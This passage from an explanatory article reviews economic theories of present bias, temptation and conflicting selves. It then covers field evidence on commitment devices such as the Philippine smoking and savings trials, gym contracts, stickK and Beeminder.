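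Evidence from individual households supports the other predictions better. Greg Kaplan, Giovanni Violante and Justin Weidner's *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (2014) found many households with substantial illiquid wealth and almost no ready cash. These households need not have present bias, since they may hold illiquid assets for the higher returns. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel's *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019) provides a sharper test, using bank records. It found that spending fell sharply when unemployment benefits ran out, although people knew when that would happen. Standard models of households short of cash could not explain this, but models with present bias or short-sightedness could. This supports β more than it supports Laibson's far-sighted consumer, who is supposed to use illiquid assets to restrain herself.

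Laibson listed several faults in his model. It does not explain how people build up savings in the first place, and it wrongly predicts that they will have nothing left in the bank after spending. It also leaves out willpower and the discipline that people get from marriage, work and friends.

### Temptation without a change of mind

People might also want commitment without disagreeing with their later selves. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) start from preferences over menus, the sets of options from which a person will choose later. A person prefers commitment if she would rather have a smaller menu than a larger one that contains it. She exercises self-control if she resists an available temptation, but resisting leaves her worse off than if the temptation had been absent.

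In their model, each option x has an ordinary value u(x) and a temptation value v(x). A menu is worth the highest available u + v, minus the highest available v. Suppose salad has u = 4 and v = 0, while cake has u = 0 and v = 3. A menu with only salad is worth 4. If the menu also has cake, she still chooses salad, but the menu is worth only 4 − 3, or 1. She would give up as much as 3 to have the cake taken off the menu, even though she wouldn't eat it. If cake had v = 6, she would eat it and the menu would be worth 6 − 6, or 0.

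Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, apply this to a choice of assets much like Laibson's. A consumer picks an illiquid asset because she knows that she would spend a liquid one too soon. In Strotz's account, her choice helps the self who makes it and frustrates the later self who would have liked to spend. Gul and Pesendorfer instead give her one ranking throughout, in which saving without temptation comes first, giving in second, and saving while resisting last. The illiquid asset is then better for her in every period, and a policy can be judged by whether she would vote for it when it is introduced.

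The most direct way to distinguish Strotz's account from the temptation model is to look for people who pay to remove an option they would have refused anyway. Strotz's consumer has no reason to do this when nothing is uncertain. But where people simply give in to temptation, no finite set of observed choices can separate his account from a suitably chosen version of the temptation model. Buying a commitment device therefore does not prove that a person is time-inconsistent. The temptation model's added flexibility also makes it harder to refute.

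Schelling had a different reason to doubt that discounting explained everything. He calculated that people who furiously scratch their hives, or ignore a regret they will feel tomorrow, would have to discount the future by 100 percent an hour or even a minute. Laibson's β avoids such absurd rates because it applies only once, but the modeler still has to decide how long the present lasts. Schelling suggested that memory might matter too. As a boy he saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. Each night he woke up freezing and resolved to put the blanket back the next day. At bedtime he was warm again, thought of Antarctica, and left it off.

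### Whose wishes should prevail

If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, the earlier and later selves want the same thing, so nobody has to choose between them. Strotz thought that they conflict. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the oldest decides how to share out the income, then dies, and the next brother takes over. The one in charge can tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, or favour the people he likes best while he still can. Strotz saw no way to say whose wishes should count as the family's, and concluded that the idea of respecting the consumer's own choices has no meaning in such a case.

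Strotz nevertheless offered a practical rule: Mr. Smith is probably as good a judge as anybody of how to divide his money between his 1960 self and his 1970 self, provided that both dates are some way off. Strotz would let him bind himself a couple of years ahead, but would worry about a man who sells himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. In Laibson's terms, the rule relies on the comparisons that β does not affect. Schelling's blanket example suggests a weakness in the rule. Distance may make people impartial, but it can also make them forget what they are asking of their later selves, as the boy did when he was still warm and found it easy to be brave about the cold.

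Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, takes a harder case from a film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab understands what is happening and begs them to stop. At first Schelling thought they should obviously go on, since Ahab would be grateful later, but he came to doubt that this gratitude proves much, because neither the man who gives thanks afterward nor the man who consents in advance is in pain. He decided that he could not weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, any more than he could weigh one person's suffering against another's, so in siding with the sailors he was only taking the side of the Ahab who wanted to live.

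Elster proposed a way to identify the authentic self. Usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only of the moment, and he took this as a reason to side with the planner. Schelling replied that both selves may be authentic, in which case the problem is how to be fair to them. He also admitted his own bias, since he wrote only when awake and "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented".

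*Binding the Self* (2023), an article in *Ethics*, argues that people may authorise others to overrule them only if their earlier instructions, more than their later protests, express the values they still hold. This would support withholding cigarettes from a smoker who still cares about her health while she craves one, but not holding someone to a vow made for a religion he has since left. The test seems right in principle, but a friend would have to apply it while the smoker is insisting that she has changed her mind.

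According to its announcement, Pelc's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* at the University of Oxford in November 2025 was about when self-imposed constraints make people freer and when they become "a form of domination", and it extended the question to governments, which may print money before an election or impose tariffs to please a domestic lobby. Elster's second thoughts about constitutions suggest that the word "domination" fits the case of governments more easily than that of individuals.

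American law mostly avoids the choice by refusing to enforce promises to oneself. Schelling's example is a guest at a weight-loss farm who asks the managers to keep him until he is thinner. If he later demands to leave, they have to let him go. Schelling thought people might deserve more legal help, and imagined smokers giving the police a permanent warrant to search their homes. But he also saw that such powers could go wrong. The self that wants to drink might get to the lawyer first and protect his right to keep liquor in the office. Someone who has sworn off tobacco might learn that he is dying and may as well smoke. Employers, judges and spouses might start to demand vows that were voluntary only in name.

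Schelling recommended cautious experiments, and thought the dangers were smallest when the government was not the enforcer. People who want to quit smoking can already bet a friend that they will. Schelling found such bets impressively effective in small groups, but doubted that a loser could be made to pay a large one, since the courts would not enforce it, so he suggested giving the money to a third party in advance.

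## Commitment devices in use

In 2006, the Green Bank of Caraga, a small bank in the southern Philippines, began to offer smokers almost exactly what Schelling had suggested. Its marketers approached smokers in the street and invited them to open an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar. For six months, customers could deposit money but not withdraw it. The bank then tested their urine for nicotine. Customers who passed got their money back without interest. If they failed or refused the test, the bank gave all of it to charity.

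A commitment device is a concrete arrangement by which a person precommits. Field experiments can show whether people want such devices, whether the devices help those who accept them, and whether people choose the ones that suit them.

### Forfeited deposits and locked accounts

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) designed the smoking trial. The bank made the offer to 781 randomly chosen smokers, and 83 (11 percent) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. A year after the offer, when nobody had money at stake any more, the bank ran a surprise test. In the control group, 9 to 15 percent passed, and the pass rate among smokers who had received the offer was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the many smokers the bank could not test. The bank offered another 603 smokers cards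 with pictures of blackened lungs and other harms. Nearly all of them took a card, but the cards had no detectable effect.

Even the low estimate is surprisingly large, given that only 11 percent signed. If the effect came only from them, signing must have raised their chance of passing the test by more than 30 percentage points. Since only 34 percent of them passed at six months, that would mean almost none would have passed without signing. Some of the estimated effect may be due to chance. Giné and colleagues also suggest that just hearing about the contract may have prompted some smokers to try to quit.

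The same bank had already tried locked savings accounts, in an experiment that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). It offered 710 customers an account that allowed no withdrawals until a date or total they chose. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so customers had no financial reason to prefer it, but 202 of them, or 28 percent, opened one. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a gain of 81 percent on their initial savings.

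That average was only marginally significant, and it did not differ reliably from the average in a third group, whom marketers had visited and urged to save in ordinary accounts. But the offer did make people about 6 percentage points more likely than those in the third group to increase their savings at all. Half of the locked accounts never received a second deposit, and of the 62 customers who locked their money until they reached a target sum, only six had reached it after a year.

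Before the offer, interviewers asked customers to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient only in the immediate choice were more likely to open an account. For men the link was not statistically significant. Strotz and Laibson would predict the women's result, although some customers may have wanted to keep the money from their relatives more than to limit their own spending.

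### Savers who set their own penalties

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested an account that, unlike a locked one, obliged savers to keep paying in. The trial involved 913 people and a different Philippine bank. Half of them could sign up to pay fixed instalments towards an expense such as school fees. Anyone who fell three instalments behind lost a penalty to charity. Customers set the penalty themselves, subject to a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, and 80 percent chose the minimum.

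The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three times the effect of a locked account that John tested alongside it. But 55 percent of those who opened an instalment account defaulted and lost about a day's wages. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because most customers either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan, and accidents would have interrupted plans at every stage. John concludes that many defaulters were partially naive, like the woman who accepted too small a fine for skipping her chore. Customers who showed present bias and seemed aware of temptation were less likely to open an account, but those who opened one set higher penalties and defaulted less. The measure of awareness was rough, since it came from a hypothetical question about how quickly people would be tempted to use up ten restaurant vouchers.

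John also compared the results of earlier studies, some of which appear below with the instalment trial.

| What people committed to | Accepted | Followed through |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saving in a locked account (the 2006 study) | 28% | 50% made a second deposit |
| Putting a tax refund into a locked account | 37% | 43% |
| Paying savings instalments (John's trial) | 27% | 45% |
| Passing a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
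| Never going 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% |
| Seeing a doctor about blood pressure, paid in advance | 14% | 34% went at least once |
| Losing weight, in a commercial bet | not known | 20% |

People who fail to follow through on a commitment contract are not always worse off for having signed it. Several of the Philippine smokers who failed the test said they had spent less on cigarettes. Still, if most users fail, the device must greatly benefit the rest to be worthwhile.

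### Contracts to go to the gym less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 outright and $80 paid only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so the only reason to take it was to put pressure on oneself. Forty-nine percent of the members took it. The share was 64 percent when the target was 8 visits and 32 percent when it was 16.

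The researchers then offered members a contract that paid $80 only if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, and those who had taken a contract to go more often were also more likely to take one to go less often, though hardly anyone can need both. The researchers found no sign that members had confused the two offers. They suggest that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth, or just like to say yes. Random mistakes also inflate demand for anything that few people want. If 5 percent want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option one time in ten, 14 percent will choose it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1).

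The members were partly aware of their present bias. Someone who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at $8. If she will pay more than that, she must also value the extra visits the incentive will lead her to make. On average, members were willing to pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit they would make in the future. But those willing to pay the most were no more likely than others to take the contracts. When the researchers told members how often they had been coming, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, fewer took a contract to go more.

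Members randomly assigned the contracts' 12-visit condition made about 3.5 more visits. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose contracts lost between $8 and $19 each on average, because many missed the target and others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. This estimate depends on a model of what exercise is worth to people. In the same model, paying every member a flat amount per visit produced the same increase in attendance and did much more good.

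### Why so few people pay for commitment

People readily accept free commitment devices in experiments. In one laboratory study, 48 of 80 people agreed to fix their future work schedule, but they were generally unwilling to pay to do so. Outside experiments, few firms sell commitment. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) finds this puzzling because many institutions restrain people in ways that seem designed for those with poor self-control. For example, universities give pop quizzes, though none advertises them, and employers set deadlines.

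Naive people don't buy commitment because they see no need for it. Uncertainty can also deter sophisticated people, a point Carrera and colleagues develop from Laibson's *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015). Suppose a gym visit brings a later benefit of $8, and the cost of the effort on the day is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10. A woman who expects her β to be 0.8 knows that she will go only when the cost is below $6.40. A contract that forces her to go every time gains her an average of about 13 cents a visit, from days when the cost is between $6.40 and $8, but loses her an average of 20 cents, from days when it is above $8. She should refuse the contract even though it is free and she knows about her present bias.

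Laibson's solution is that people get commitment without asking for it. Job seekers may not foresee that they will need deadlines, but they can find out which firms have contented staff. If sensible deadlines make workers better off, firms that impose them will attract people without mentioning the deadlines. He adds that this works badly when the consequences come late, as with health and retirement savings, or when nobody publishes how earlier customers fared.

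Recent evidence also favours ordinary arrangements over financial penalties. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, studied HIV testing among men in Malawi. Giving the men an appointment more than doubled the testing rate, whereas most of those who put their own money at risk lost it. An appointment creates some pressure to turn up but carries little penalty for missing it, so it is safer to offer to people who misjudge themselves.

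### stickK

Ian Ayres, Jordan Goldberg and Dean Karlan founded stickK, a website that offers contracts like the smokers' for any goal. A user states what he will do and by when. He can add a stake, name a referee to confirm his reports, and choose who gets the money if he fails. Karlan had also worked on both Green Bank trials, and the article on smoking discloses that he was stickK's president.

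The money can go to a charity or to an "anti-charity", a cause the user dislikes. In *Compensating Commitments*, Abramowicz and Ayres (2010) cite an earlier version of the idea, weight-loss programmes from around 1980 in which clients forfeited money to the organisation they hated most. Someone who values a $100 gift to his favourite charity at $60 loses only $40 by failing. If he would pay $50 to keep the same money from a cause he detests, failing costs him $150. The anti-charity therefore makes a given stake more effective, but also makes failure more painful.

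A referee makes false reports harder, but a friend in that role may take pity on the user, much as the third party in Schelling's house bet might agree to release the buyer. A charity cannot release the user once the referee has reported a failure.

Records from a site like stickK can show what goals and stakes people choose and how often they report success. They cannot by themselves show that stakes cause success, because determined people may be more willing to risk money. The smoking trial had the same problem among the smokers who signed. Those who passed the test had saved about 1,080 pesos on average, and those who failed about 277. But the smokers chose how much to deposit, and those who had already given up trying to quit had little reason to keep depositing. To measure the effect of the stake, a site would have to assign stakes at random.

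Abramowicz and Ayres also propose a way to make commitment cheaper. In their example, a dieter has a 10 percent chance of losing thirty pounds in a year, which rises to 40 percent if he must forfeit $10,000 for failing. He could sell the right to the forfeit to an investor, who should pay nearly $6,000 for a 60 percent chance of receiving $10,000. The dieter still has $10,000 to lose, but on average the arrangement costs him little. stickK did not offer such contracts when they wrote. The investor gains if the diet fails, however, and so might tempt the dieter to overeat.

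### Beeminder

Daniel Reeves and Bethany Soule founded Beeminder, which emphasizes timing more. In *How To Do What You Want*, Reeves (2010) describes someone who bets that he will lose twenty pounds in a year. He may ignore the bet for ten months and starve himself for the last two. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people with the gym contracts put off their visits and then crammed, which suggests that this is a real danger.

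Beeminder makes the user keep up every day. He picks a number to track, such as his weight or the hours he spends writing, and the site draws a line from his current number to his goal. Early versions drew a "Yellow Brick Road", a band wide enough to allow for normal daily changes in weight. Beeminder now calls it the Bright Red Line and explains on its blog, "If your datapoints cross that line, we take your money." The company therefore earns money from its users' failures. The bank in John's trial gave its penalties to charity partly to avoid the suspicion that it was profiting from its customers' failures.

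Each time a user crosses the line, the pledge for the next failure goes up. This is a sensible remedy for the mistake that John describes. The woman with the chore will skip it and pay a fine of 1, but a later fine of 3 will make her do it. The remedy works less well for someone who fails because some days are too hard, since each bad day then costs more than the last.

Users can also make a goal easier, but the change takes effect only after about a week, a delay Beeminder calls the akrasia horizon. Its blog explains that people understand their own interests when they consider them dispassionately, but judge badly in the moment. A user who could loosen the goal at once would do so at eleven at night with the day's work undone. With the delay, he still has to do the work tonight, but he can escape a goal that has stopped making sense. Reeves therefore says that the contract gives up as little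 flexibility as possible. The delay keeps β from affecting the decision, as does the time it takes to sell an illiquid asset in Laibson's model. Both fail if the temptation lasts longer than the delay.

In November 2010 Reeves promised his readers $1,000 if he had not published another article by 1 December, and another $1,000 if he strayed from his road before the end of the year. He kept the money, then staked $5,000 on continuing until May. He sold that contract to two buyers, who would have collected if he had failed, but he kept that money too.

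### Akrasia and the rationalists

Reeves's essay is about akrasia, the Greek philosophers' word for acting against one's own judgment. He distinguishes it from a change of mind, because people later regret an evening in front of the television. He believes there is "one true self", the one not being influenced by immediate consequences, and that talk of several selves is only a figure of speech. Schelling was much less sure which self to side with.

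In the essay's poll of readers' own devices, the most popular was deleting games from one's computer, with 1,609 votes, followed by signing up for a class in something one could practise alone. Reeves considers most such tricks too weak and thinks people fail because they do not commit hard enough. John's evidence on defaulters supports this view. The gym contracts are evidence against it, since a larger stake also means a larger loss for those who miss the target.

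Akrasia, or weakness of will, has long been a popular subject on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members call themselves rationalists and try to correct errors in their own thinking. Commitment contracts appeal to them because the contracts treat akrasia as something to predict and plan around. Members also combined the contracts with techniques that involve no stake. Writing on a mailing list for "akratics", Reeves (2014) advised readers in *beeminding bucket lists and the anti-resolution resolution* to take a tiny action whenever they hear themselves say "I should". A reader compared this with a method taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with roots in the same community.

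Some users write warmly about Beeminder. The online journal *future akrasia* praises it as "a blank canvas" on which to track anything, in this case calories. In 2014 Jess Whittlestone wrote on Beeminder's blog about trying to talk to strangers more often. Reeves reports that many people who accept his argument still recoil at involving money, and that some ask why they should pay for one bad day if they reach the goal in the end. He replies that people already fail to keep rules that let them catch up later. When he tried publishing his progress instead of risking money, he felt very little shame at drifting a little further from his target line each day.

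Enthusiastic reports about Beeminder come from the people it suits best. The company lists ambition, self-awareness and enough integrity not to enter false numbers among the traits they need. The Philippine smokers and savers had not sought out a commitment device, so their results better indicate what would happen if a bank or an employer offered one to everybody.

On LessWrong, people also use "precommitment" for a disposition that no device enforces, such as being the kind of person who will keep a promise to pay a rescuer after reaching safety. Some readers there have objected that this blurs the term, which they would reserve for commitments that restrict one's later choices.
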